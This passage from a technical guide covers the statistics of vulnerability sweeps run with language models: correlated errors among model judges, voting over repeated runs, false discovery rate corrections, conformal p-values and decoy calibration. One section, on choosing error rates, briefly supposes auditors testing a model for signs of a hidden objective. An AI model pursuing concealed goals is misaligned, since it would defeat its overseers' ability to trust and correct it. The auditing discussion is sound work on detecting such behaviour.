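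Adding more models soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their average error correlation, ρ, was 0.391. Dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the same factor as in the beta-binomial variance, gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one would be expected. Unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, but unanimity was still much weaker evidence than it looked.

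Average correlations between models can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted between 2% and 3%. Anyone planning to combine several scanners should therefore count how often all of them fail on the same unit, rather than rely on pairwise correlations.

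The evidence from security is mixed. Dahiya and colleagues found some harmless functions that every model they tested flagged. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), by contrast, five models searched security logs for traces of an attack, and 350 distinct false positives were each reported by only one or two models. With one way of presenting the logs, only 19 were reported by four or more. This may be because an open-ended search of a log offers more ways to be wrong than a yes-or-no question about a function. Voting would have worked well there, but it can also lower recall. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) required 60% of its models to agree, which reduced false positives when the models checked patches but missed real vulnerabilities that only a few of them had noticed.

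Giving one model several roles is a weaker form of variety. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combined four reviewers, one each for security flaws, incorrect behaviour, slow code and poor style, and relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 for the harder judgments. The test set had 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 fixed ones. Reporting anything that the security or correctness reviewer flagged gave a recall of 82.7% and a false positive rate of 85%. A weighted vote of all four lowered these to 37.7% and 35.3%. Under either rule, a flag was about as likely on fixed code as on vulnerable code, so it was almost no evidence of a vulnerability. Fixed samples are a hard test because they may differ from the vulnerable ones by a single check, but voting did not make the system better at detecting that difference.

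### Retrying until a checker accepts

Some systems have a model propose answers until an automatic checker accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with programs that had to pass a set of tests. The tests had gaps, so some wrong programs passed. More attempts do not make a wrong program any less likely to pass, so accuracy has a limit that no number of attempts can raise. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

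The limit is more severe in a sweep because most files have no bug to find. Suppose a model keeps proposing vulnerabilities in a clean file, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of them. If the checker's errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one false claim within 20 attempts. As with the union rule, this chance grows with the number of attempts.

Running the checker several times on each claim sometimes helps. Iyengar shows that a majority vote of checkers lowers the highest precision attainable on a task exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On a set of maths problems, going from one call to nine among eight model judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of right answers by a factor of only 1.026. A third of the wrong answers were accepted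 by at least six of the eight judges, so the vote reinforced the error. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7%. Finding out which case applied required testing the judges on labelled answers.

### Choosing k and m from a pilot

A pilot is a small trial with the same model, prompt and settings as the planned sweep. It should run the model repeatedly on the same units and measure the results, because recall and false positive rate from single runs cannot show how many errors recur.

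A team can measure false alarms by running the scanner, say, ten times on each file in a random sample from the target. Since nearly all the files are clean, reviewers only need to examine those with enough flags to pass the lowest threshold being considered. In the kernel example with 175 recurring false alarms, a sample of 3,000 files would yield about 18 files with three or more flags, about 15 of them false alarms. That would put the false positive rate of the 3-of-10 vote between roughly 0.3% and 0.8%, which is precise enough to show that recurring errors are a serious problem.

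The same sample would contain only about three bugs, too few to estimate recall. Old versions of the software with vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed can supply more. With 50 such bugs, a measured recall of 70% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. The measured recall may also be too high, because the model may have read about published vulnerabilities during training. Patched versions of the same functions are useful for finding recurring errors, but they are harder than typical clean files and would exaggerate the sweep's false positive rate.

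Ten pilot runs are enough to evaluate every smaller plan. If a unit received x flags in K pilot runs, a vote needing m flags out of k runs would report it with probability

Σ C(x, j) C(K − x, k − j) / C(K, k), summed from j = m to k

Averaging this over the known bugs estimates recall, and averaging it over the clean files estimates the false positive rate. Neither estimate assumes that units are equally difficult. Combining the two estimates with the expected base rate gives the precision of each plan, as in the kernel table.

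In the kernel example with recurring errors, four plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Real bugs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 24.5 | 350 | 6.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 27.4 | 177 | 13% |
| 2 of 5 | 33.9 | 184 | 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.9 | 175 | 17% |

The 2-of-5 vote gets most of the benefit. Compared with a single run, it finds nine more bugs and saves about 157 hours of review, assuming an hour per candidate. Another five runs would find one more bug and remove about nine false alarms, which could still be worth it if runs are cheap enough.

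Iyengar tested a more elaborate version of this approach, which uses a labelled pilot to decide how many attempts and checks to run. On tasks outside the pilot, its success rate came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. When the planner assumed that errors were independent, its losses were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large. These tests involved choosing correct answers rather than finding vulnerabilities, but treating correlated errors as independent should also worsen results in vulnerability searches.

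A team should choose k and m on one part of the pilot and measure the error rates on the rest, since the plan that does best on a small sample does so partly by luck. It should then keep k and m fixed during the sweep, because stopping as soon as one run flags a file makes a single flag enough, whatever k is. If the model or prompt changes, the team needs a new pilot. If most of the false alarms that survive the vote were flagged by every run, more runs will not remove them, and the team needs a different kind of check, such as trying to trigger the fault.

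## Choosing an error rate and applying the correction

A vote over repeated runs leaves one result per unit. A correction procedure then sets how strong a result must be to report the unit as a finding, and this threshold has to get stricter as the number of units grows. The procedure needs one p-value per unit, which a team can obtain by comparing the unit's score with the scores of units known to be clean. Procedures differ in which error rate they limit and in what they assume about how the p-values depend on one another.

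Suppose a small sweep of ten units gives the p-values in the table below. Without correction, we would report the first six at a threshold of 0.05. The other columns show the thresholds that four procedures set at each rank when the error rate is 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
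| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
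| Units reported | | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate to a chosen level α. It divides α by the number of tests, m, and reports every unit with a p-value of at most α/m. By Boole's inequality, the probability of reporting at least one clean unit is no more than the sum of the clean units' individual probabilities of being reported. Each of those probabilities is at most α/m, and there are at most m clean units, so the sum is at most α. This holds however the p-values depend on one another.

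*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a procedure that can report more units with the same guarantee. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the second smallest with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports the units before it. In the example it stops at the third, because 0.012 is more than 0.05/8.

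The looser thresholds still keep the probability of reporting any clean unit at or below α. Suppose m₀ of the m units are clean. By Boole's inequality, their p-values all exceed α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. The procedure passes at most m − m₀ affected units before it reaches the first clean one, so the threshold there is at most α/m₀. If the clean units' p-values all exceed α/m₀, the procedure stops there and reports no clean units.

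Holm's procedure never reports fewer units than Bonferroni's and needs no further assumptions, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's for a list of findings. The gain depends on how many units have the problem. In Holm's example of ten tests, with four very strong effects, two moderate ones and four nulls, Bonferroni's procedure detects both moderate effects 44% of the time and Holm's detects both 57% of the time. In the kernel example, Holm's threshold would be only 0.1% looser than Bonferroni's even after the procedure had reported all 35 buggy files.

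### Benjamini-Hochberg

The standard procedure for limiting the FDR comes from Benjamini and Hochberg. It has four steps:

1. Choose the FDR limit, q, before looking at the results.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Report the k units with the smallest p-values, or none if no rank qualifies.

The list can include units whose p-values exceed their own thresholds. If the third p-value in the example were 0.016 instead of 0.012, it would exceed its threshold of 0.015, but the procedure would still report that unit because the fifth p-value meets its threshold.

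The thresholds come from a rough estimate of the share of findings on the list that are false. If we list every unit with a p-value up to t, we expect at most mt false findings. With m = 10 and t = 0.024, that is 0.24 false findings on a list of five, or 4.8%. Adding the sixth unit raises t to 0.041, and 0.41 out of six is 6.8%. The procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is no more than q.

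The estimate alone doesn't prove that the FDR is at most q, because the procedure chooses t after seeing the data. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a short proof for independent p-values. For any one clean unit, the other p-values determine the length k that the list will have if that unit is on it. The unit gets onto the list only if its p-value is at most kq/m. A clean unit's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this has probability kq/m, and independence means that knowing k does not change that probability. A clean unit on the list makes up 1/k of it, so its expected contribution to the false share is kq/m × 1/k = q/m, whatever k is. Adding this up over the m₀ clean units gives an FDR of qm₀/m, which is at most q.

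### When p-values depend on one another

Results in a sweep are rarely independent. Files copied from the same template get similar scores, and the same mistake can recur across many files.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a stronger result on a clean unit must never make strong results on the other units less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed results meet this condition if no clean unit's result is negatively correlated with any other result. The affected units can depend on each other in any way. Shared mistakes on similar files probably create this form of positive dependence. SAE latents are less certain to meet the condition, because two latents that rarely activate on the same text can have negatively correlated results. Tests that look for a correlation in either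 direction need a stricter condition. This form of positive dependence is sufficient but not necessary, and the procedure still controlled the FDR in simulations of some comparisons that lack it.

For any other kind of dependence, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

and then follows the same four steps. The reason is that a clean unit whose p-value lies between (j − 1)q/m and jq/m can only be on a list of at least j units, so it makes up at most 1/j of the list. Its p-value falls in that interval with probability q/m. Summing over all j gives an expected contribution of at most q/m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), and the smaller q cancels the sum.

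The sum is 2.93 for ten tests and about 11 for 35,000, so a 5% limit on the kernel becomes about 0.45%. Benjamini and Yekutieli consider their own correction unnecessary in most cases. A team could reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg for a bug queue and check whether the most important findings also pass the stricter version.

Both procedures now have better versions. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025) constructed one that never does worse than Benjamini-Yekutieli under arbitrary dependence, in *Bringing closure to FDR control*. Goeman (2026) did the same for Benjamini-Hochberg in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that this second improvement holds under positive dependence and a somewhat weaker condition. Both improvements use e-values, another measure of evidence.

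### Q-values

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the FDR at qm₀/m, which is stricter than necessary when many units have the property. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, make up for this by estimating the clean share, m₀/m. Half of all clean units should have p-values above 0.5, and few affected units should. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 and dividing by m therefore gives an estimate that tends to be slightly high. The estimated FDR at a threshold t is then

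(estimated clean share × m × t) / (number of p-values up to t)

A unit's q-value is the lowest estimated FDR of any list that includes it. Reporting every unit with a q-value of at most 5% gives a list with an FDR of about 5%.

Storey and Tibshirani compared the activity of 3,170 genes in two kinds of hereditary breast tumour and estimated that 67% of the genes did not differ. Their method, which uses this estimate, reported 160 genes at a 5% false discovery rate, while Benjamini-Hochberg reported 88. A sweep of latents could gain as much from the method if a large share of them carry some information about sentiment. A sweep of the kernel would gain almost nothing, because the clean share there is 99.9%.

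The q-value method needs many tests. In the ten-unit example, only one p-value is above 0.5, so the method estimates that 20% of the units are clean. At the 5% level, it would then report eight units, including the one with a p-value of 0.2.

### The local false discovery rate

A q-value describes a whole list. Storey and Tibshirani warn that a gene with a q-value of 0.013 can have a much higher chance than 1.3% of being a false positive, because the list also includes genes with stronger evidence. The local false discovery rate is the probability that one particular unit is clean, given its score. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, treats the scores as a mixture of two groups, clean and affected. If π is the base rate, g₀(z) is the density of the score z among clean units and g(z) its density among all units, Bayes' rule gives

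local FDR = (1 − π)g₀(z) / g(z)

In a large sweep, one can estimate g by counting the scores in a narrow range. Efron's example compares 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Seventeen genes had scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where about 2.7 clean genes would be expected, so the local FDR is about 2.7/17, or 16%. A smoothed estimate is 24%.

The FDR of a list is the average of the local rates of everything on it, so the last units added are usually more likely to be false than the average. Near the cut-off in the prostate data, the local rate is about twice the list's, so a list with an FDR of 10% would end with genes that have about a 20% chance of being false. Efron suggests reporting genes with a local rate of up to 20%, a limit he admits is subjective. To meet the same limit in the kernel, where the prior odds that a file is buggy are 1 to 999, a score would have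 to be about 4,000 times as common in buggy files as in clean ones.

A team can also adjust a unit's local rate for what it already knows about that unit. In one of Efron's calculations, 90% of all genes are clean and a certain score has a local rate of 40%. If earlier work had given a gene with that score an even chance of being involved, its rate would be only 6.9%. A similar adjustment makes sense for a file with a long history of vulnerabilities, as long as the team sets the prior probability before the sweep.

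### Choosing a rate for an audit

Family-wise control suits an audit in which one false finding would make the conclusion wrong. Suppose auditors test for 30 signs that a model has a hidden objective, and will publicly accuse its developer if they find any of them. One false positive is then enough to cause a false accusation, so the auditors should apply Holm's procedure across all 30 tests.

FDR control would be risky here because strong findings make it easier for weak ones to pass. Suppose the auditors test 100 behaviours, one of which would indicate a hidden objective, and the model has 19 harmless quirks with tiny p-values. At a 5% FDR limit, the twentieth finding passes with a p-value of up to 0.01, compared with 0.0005 under Bonferroni. If that finding is false, only 5% of the list is wrong, but the error could be a false report of a hidden objective.

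Benjamini and Hochberg present a similar effect as an advantage. In a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, the comparison of death rates was one of 15 and had a p-value of 0.0095. That is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, which was 0.013 because three comparisons of allergic reactions and bleeding had even smaller p-values. They argue that the claim of lower mortality therefore has adequate support. That is reasonable if mortality is one of many signs that a treatment is better overall. If the audience will remember only the claim about mortality, the stricter threshold is safer.

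For a queue of possible bugs, the FDR is usually the better choice. Someone will check every entry, so a false one wastes an hour but does not discredit the others. The limit can be much higher than 5%, since it only has to match the share of checking time the team is willing to waste.

### Counting the cost of a missed flaw

Both error rates concern only false findings. An empty list of findings satisfies any limit on either rate, even if the sweep missed a critical flaw. A team that cares about missed flaws has to assign a penalty to them.

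Suppose that reviewing a candidate costs $100 and always settles whether the bug is real. Missing an ordinary bug costs $1,000, missing a critical one costs $100,000, and one real bug in ten is critical. The average missed bug then costs $10,900. Reviewing a candidate is worthwhile if its probability of being real, multiplied by $10,900, is more than $100. That probability must therefore be above about 0.9%.

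In the kernel example, a file flagged by a single run has a 6.5% chance of containing a bug, and skipping it has an expected cost of about $710. The team should review all 374 flagged files, even though the list exceeds any customary FDR limit. Each unflagged file has a 0.03% chance of containing a bug, and skipping it has an expected cost of about $3, so the unflagged files are not worth reviewing. If none of the bugs could be critical, skipping a flagged file would cost only $65 on average, and the team should not review the flagged files either unless it can first improve the list with more runs.

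*The edge of discovery* (2022) applies the same reasoning to local false discovery rates. If ω is the cost of a false discovery divided by the benefit of a true one, a unit is worth reporting when its local rate is below 1/(1 + ω). In the example, a false alarm costs $100 and a true finding saves $10,800 after the cost of the review, so the limit is about 99%. The costs can differ between files, so a parser that reads untrusted data justifies a review at a much lower probability of a real finding than a script that only developers run.

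The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows precisely what a missed critical flaw costs. Here, reviewing the flagged files would be worth the money unless that cost were below roughly $6,400, about a sixteenth of the figure used, so the decision doesn't depend on an exact figure.

### What belongs to one family

A family is the set of tests that one correction covers. It should include every test that could have produced a flag. A team that scans 35,000 files and corrects only for the 374 that were flagged has corrected for about 1% of its tests.

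Repeated runs on a file test the same claim, as do several prompts or models looking for the same problem, so their results should be combined into one p-value for the file. Multiplying the smallest of five p-values by five is a simple way to do this that is valid under any dependence. Trying five prompts and reporting only the longest list, without correcting for the other four, hides tests. Different bug classes are different claims, so scanning 35,000 files for twenty classes makes 700,000 tests if each report names a class. Auditing ten models for hidden objectives also tests ten separate claims. Scans repeated every month need methods designed for tests that arrive over time.

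Pooling these tests or splitting them into several families can change the results considerably. Splitting weakens family-wise control, because two families at 5% each can have a combined error rate of nearly 10%. The FDR is less sensitive to this choice. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of low-level lead exposure in children, which had 35 outcomes in three groups. Using a family-wise method similar to Holm's, they found six significant outcomes when they corrected each group separately, but two when they pooled all 35. Using Benjamini-Hochberg, they found the same nine either way.

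Pooling groups of tests can still distort an FDR analysis if the groups differ. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, compared brain scans of six dyslexic and six non-dyslexic children at 15,443 locations. A pooled analysis at a 10% FDR gave 198 discoveries, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves gave 281 in the front and none in the back. The pooled threshold was too strict for the front and too loose for the back.

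The same thing can happen in code. Suppose a system has 1,000 driver files, 100 of them with unmistakable bugs, and 10,000 other files with no bugs at all. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% over all 11,000 files reports about 111, of which 11 are false. That is the promised rate, but about ten of the 11 are outside the drivers, where every finding is false. Efron's paper gives a formula that reveals the problem:

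FDR in a group = overall FDR × (group's share of clean units that pass the threshold) / (group's share of the list)

If clean files are equally likely to pass everywhere in the codebase, 92% of those that pass should be non-driver files. Non-driver files make up only 9% of the list, so their FDR is roughly 100%, compared with 10% overall. Separate analyses of driver and non-driver files would usually report nothing outside the drivers. Within the drivers, the threshold would be about 11 times looser and could let in bugs with weaker evidence.

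But clean units in different places may have different typical scores. Most of the 198 locations in the brain study came from one band where scores were higher overall, perhaps because of the scanner. When Efron compared the 1,956 locations around that band with their own typical scores, none stood out. If a model gives higher scores to all C code, C files need their own comparison group.

Splitting a sweep into families can fail when the families are too small or contain no true findings. If each file is its own family, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% applies no correction and reports about 1,750 clean files in the kernel. If a team splits its sweep into 100 bug classes, none of which occurs in the code, and applies a 10% limit to each, each class has a 10% chance of reporting false bugs, so about ten classes will. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that controlling the error rate in each family also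 controls it overall only if the families are large and contain some true findings. Efron suggests making families large enough that at least ten results are expected to pass the threshold, which means 1,000 units if about 1% pass. Splitting by subsystem or language will often satisfy this, but splitting by file never will. The team should choose the families before the sweep, since otherwise it can pick whichever grouping gives the result it wants.

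### How much one sweep can differ from the average

The chance that a given list is much worse than the FDR limit depends on how many real problems exist. Suppose all real bugs have p-values near zero and the clean files' results are independent. With 100 such bugs, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% produces a list that is more than 20% false in fewer than one sweep in 1,000. With 24 bugs this happens in about 4% of sweeps, and with five bugs in about 16%.

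Dependence can make the variation much larger. In the most extreme case, a system has no bugs and every file gets the same p-value. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% then reports nothing in 90% of sweeps and every file in the other 10%, so the FDR is exactly the 10% target. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2008) notes that in the less extreme cases that occur in practice, FDR estimates remain roughly right on average despite correlation.

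The true findings on a list can also vary between repeats of a study. Efron estimated that about 420 of the 6,033 genes in the prostate study were involved in the disease, but only 51 had a local false discovery rate below 20%. Repeating the study with new patients would probably produce a list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. A small overlap between two sweeps can therefore mean that the test is too weak to find most of the real problems in one attempt, so it does not show that either list is mostly false.

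*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) offers a guarantee for the specific list a team has. The method simulates how the p-values of clean units can vary when they all share one calibration set. It then gives an upper bound on the false share at every possible threshold, and all the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A team can therefore look at the results before picking a threshold.

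Ordinary FDR control does not let a team change the limit after seeing the results. If a 5% limit gives a short list and the team raises it to 10%, the 10% guarantee no longer holds. Storey and Tibshirani argue that people can consider all q-value cut-offs at once, but their argument requires a very large number of tests with only weak dependence between them. A sweep of 35,000 files includes enough tests, but a model that repeats one mistake across hundreds of files may violate the weak-dependence condition. Unless a team uses bounds like those of Song and colleagues, it should fix the FDR limit in advance.

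## Turning model scores into valid p-values

A language model may rate a file 9 out of 10 for its chance of containing a vulnerability, but Benjamini-Hochberg cannot use that rating because it is not a p-value. The rating would be strong evidence if only one clean file in 10,000 scored 9 or higher, and nearly worthless if one in five did. A team can check by running the model on files it knows to be clean and ranking each new file's score among theirs.

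### Ranking a file among clean ones

The clean files form a calibration set. If there are n of them, a new file's conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration files scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration files score at least as high as the new file, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

This p-value is valid if the clean files in the sweep and those in the calibration set are exchangeable, which roughly means that only chance decided which files went into which set. A clean file's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of being in the top five. This holds for any scoring model. A poor model gives buggy and clean files similar p-values, so it misses more bugs but does not produce more false findings.

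The team has to choose the model, the prompt and the scoring rule without using the calibration set. If it tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that gives the calibration files the lowest scores, those files will score lower than the clean files in the sweep, and the p-values will be too small.

Whole-number ratings limit how small a p-value can be. If 1% of clean files get 10 out of 10, no file can have a p-value below about 0.01. In a sweep of 35,000 files with a 10% FDR limit, Benjamini-Hochberg would then report nothing unless at least 3,500 files got a 10. Averaging the ratings from several runs gives a finer scale, as does using the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes".

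The p-values are not independent because they all rely on the same calibration set. If the calibration files happen to score unusually high, all the p-values in the sweep rise together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the FDR under this positive dependence.

Conformal selection applies Benjamini-Hochberg to such p-values to pick out promising units. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) used it to choose which AI-written X-ray reports were good enough to pass to doctors. They point out that exchangeability holds when the calibration units are a random sample from the same pool as the units under test. For a sweep, the safest calibration set is therefore a random sample of the target's own files.

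### How many clean files a sweep needs

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), reached when a file outscores the whole calibration set. To report 40 of 35,000 files at an FDR of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg requires p-values of at most 40 × 0.1/35,000, or about 0.000114. That takes at least 8,749 clean calibration files, and with exactly that many, all 40 files must score above every one of them. Shorter lists and stricter limits need more:

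| Files reported out of 35,000 | FDR limit 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349,999 | 174,999 | 69,999 |
| 10 | 34,999 | 17,499 | 6,999 |
| 40 | 8,749 | 4,374 | 1,749 |
| 400 | 874 | 437 | 174 |

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, derive the same rule by analyzing power. They find that the calibration set should have about m/(αk) units, where m is the number of tests, α the FDR limit and k the number of detectable effects. They also prove that with far fewer calibration units than tests, no other procedure based on the same scores can in general control the FDR and still detect nearly as many effects as Benjamini-Hochberg would with exact p-values.

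The minimum calibration set of 8,749 files leaves no margin. Suppose a perfect scanner scores all 35 buggy files in the kernel above every clean file. Their p-values are then all 1/8,750, which is small enough only if the list contains at least 40 files. The procedure therefore reports nothing unless at least five clean files also outscore the whole calibration set, which happens in about a third of sweeps. Doubling the calibration set solves this, because a list of 20 is then long enough.

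Nobody has to review all 8,749 files, which at an hour each would take far longer than the 374 hours needed to check everything a single run flags. A random sample of that size from the kernel contains about nine buggy files. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that such contamination usually makes the p-values too large. If the nine bugs score high, they outrank bugs in the sweep and keep them from being flagged. If the scanner misses the nine and they score low, they do little harm. By the paper's formula, they could raise a 1% error rate to 1.001% at most.

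The remedy is to review only the highest-scoring calibration files, perhaps 50 of them, and remove those that have bugs. Removing the top scorers without checking them is a mistake because some are clean files with misleadingly high scores, and the calibration set needs those most. In Bashari and colleagues' experiments, unchecked removal could push the error rate well above its limit.

The sampled files are also excluded from the sweep, which slightly lowers the requirement. A team could split the 35,000 files into 7,000 for calibration and 28,000 for testing and still report a list of 40 files.

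### The false share of one list

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as sweeps, but a team usually has only one of each. Suppose a codebase has 40 buggy files that outscore all the clean ones, and the calibration set has 8,749 files. On average, the list will contain the 40 buggy files and four clean ones. But the number of clean files varies widely because the cut-off depends on a single calibration file, the highest-scoring one. In about 20% of sweeps the list contains no clean files, and in about 11% it contains at least ten, so a fifth or more of the list is false.

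Song and colleagues' bounds on the share of false findings in a specific list rely on the p-values depending only on how the scores rank. The joint distribution of the clean files' p-values therefore depends on the number of files and not on the scanner, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. In this example, applying the same reasoning to one cut-off gives a probability of about 91% that there are at most ten false findings. In that case, at most 23% of a list of 44 would be false. Bounds that cover every cut-off at once are looser.

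Song and colleagues tested their bounds on 30,060 pairs of drugs and target proteins. The bounds held at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs, against a goal of 90%. They also simulated an analyst who starts with a 5% FDR limit and raises it five percentage points at a time until the list includes at least 5% of the test pairs. The analyst's final limit tended to understate the actual share of false discoveries, while the bounds stayed above it. The bounds also assume exchangeability, so they offer no protection if the calibration files differ from the target.

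### Calibrating on wrong answers

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, use conformal p-values to decide which of a model's answers people can accept without checking. The null hypothesis in their method, Conformal Labeling, is that an answer is wrong. It works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of n questions and find that the model got n₀ of them wrong.
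2. The model's uncertainty about each answer becomes its score. This can be one minus the probability that the model gave to its choice.
3. Each unchecked answer gets a p-value from its rank among the wrong answers. The p-value is small if the model was more certain of this answer than of nearly all the wrong ones.
4. Benjamini-Hochberg runs at the level α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) instead of α. This makes up for the fact that many null hypotheses are false, much as q-values do.

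Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. On a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was wrong 28.9% of the time. With a 10% limit, the method accepted 55% of its answers, and 9.9% of those were wrong. The method kept about 70% of the correct answers, compared with 30% for Benjamini-Hochberg at the unadjusted level. On a small set of programming tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 7.3% of the time. With a 5% limit, the method accepted 71% of its programs, and 4.8% of those were wrong.

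The experiments also compared stated confidence with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Both kept the FDR within the limit, but at a limit of 7%, the method kept over half of the correct answers when it used the probabilities and only about a quarter when it used stated confidence, even averaged over ten trials. Ratings out of ten are therefore usable when a provider hides the probabilities, but using them may mean losing many findings.

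Conformal Labeling works better on a long list of candidates than on a raw sweep. Suppose a team has 10,000 vulnerability reports, 10% of them false, and finds 100 false ones when it reviews a random 1,000. To select a subset of the remaining 9,000 with an FDR of 2%, it can run Benjamini-Hochberg at 19.8% instead of 2%, because only about a tenth of the reports are false. At that level, a list of about 450 reports is long enough to pass. So 1,000 reviews may be enough, provided the score separates real reports from false ones well. In a raw sweep of the kernel, where nearly every file is clean, the adjustment would hardly help.

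### Decoys in proteomics

Decoys are an alternative to reviewing real units, because whoever makes a decoy knows that it lacks the problem. Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, use them routinely. A mass spectrometer breaks peptides (short pieces of protein) into fragments and records the fragments' masses as a spectrum. Software then picks the database peptide that best matches each spectrum. Many of these matches are wrong, sometimes because the right peptide is not in the database.

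He, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Make an equal-sized set of decoys by reversing or shuffling the real sequences.
2. Search the real sequences and the decoys together, and keep only the best match for each spectrum.
3. For a given cut-off score, count the real sequences (T) and decoys (D) among the matches that reach it.
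4. Estimate the FDR as D/T, and use the lowest cut-off at which this stays within the limit.

The estimate assumes that a wrong match is equally likely to land on a decoy or a real sequence. If 1,000 matches to real sequences and 50 matches to decoys pass, about 50 of the 1,000 are probably wrong, for an FDR of 5%.

He and colleagues prove that this estimate is not too low on average at a fixed cut-off, but that using it to choose the cut-off can push the FDR far above the limit. Suppose someone searches the wrong database, so that every match is wrong. Half the time, the best-scoring match is a real sequence. D/T at that score is then 0/1, so the procedure reports at least that match, and everything it reports is false. The FDR is therefore at least 50%, even if the limit is 1%.

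Using (D + 1)/T instead solves the problem. Each wrong match is like a coin toss between real and decoy, so on average less than one wrong real match comes before the first decoy in the ranking. The same reasoning applies between one decoy and the next, so D + 1 is a safe estimate of the number of wrong real matches. The extra 1 also sets a minimum length for the list. With a 1% limit, the procedure reports nothing unless at least 100 real matches pass the cutoff.

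The proof requires the coin tosses to be independent. They are not independent if several spectra come from the same peptide and the software makes the same mistake on each, so He and colleagues' guarantee applies only after merging repeated identifications. Similarly, if a code scanner makes the same false claim about many files, those claims need to be merged before the guarantee applies.

### Decoys made of code

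The simplest way to use decoys in a code scan, where they do not compete with files for a match, is to scan them alongside the real files as the calibration set. The decoys can be patched versions of vulnerable functions or safe functions written for the purpose. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) assembled 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, with the surrounding code needed to judge them. Even with 2,000 decoys, a kernel scan at a 10% FDR limit could flag files only in lists of 175 or more.

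The scanner must be as likely to flag a decoy as an ordinary clean file. Suppose it flags 1% of the kernel's clean files, or about 350. If it flags 10% of the decoys, the team will estimate 3,500 false alarms and may discard a good list. If it flags only 0.1% because the decoys are short and tidy, the team will estimate 35 and trust a bad list. Patched functions are harder to recognize as clean than typical clean files, so the scanner probably flags them too often. It could flag functions written to be safe either too often or too rarely.

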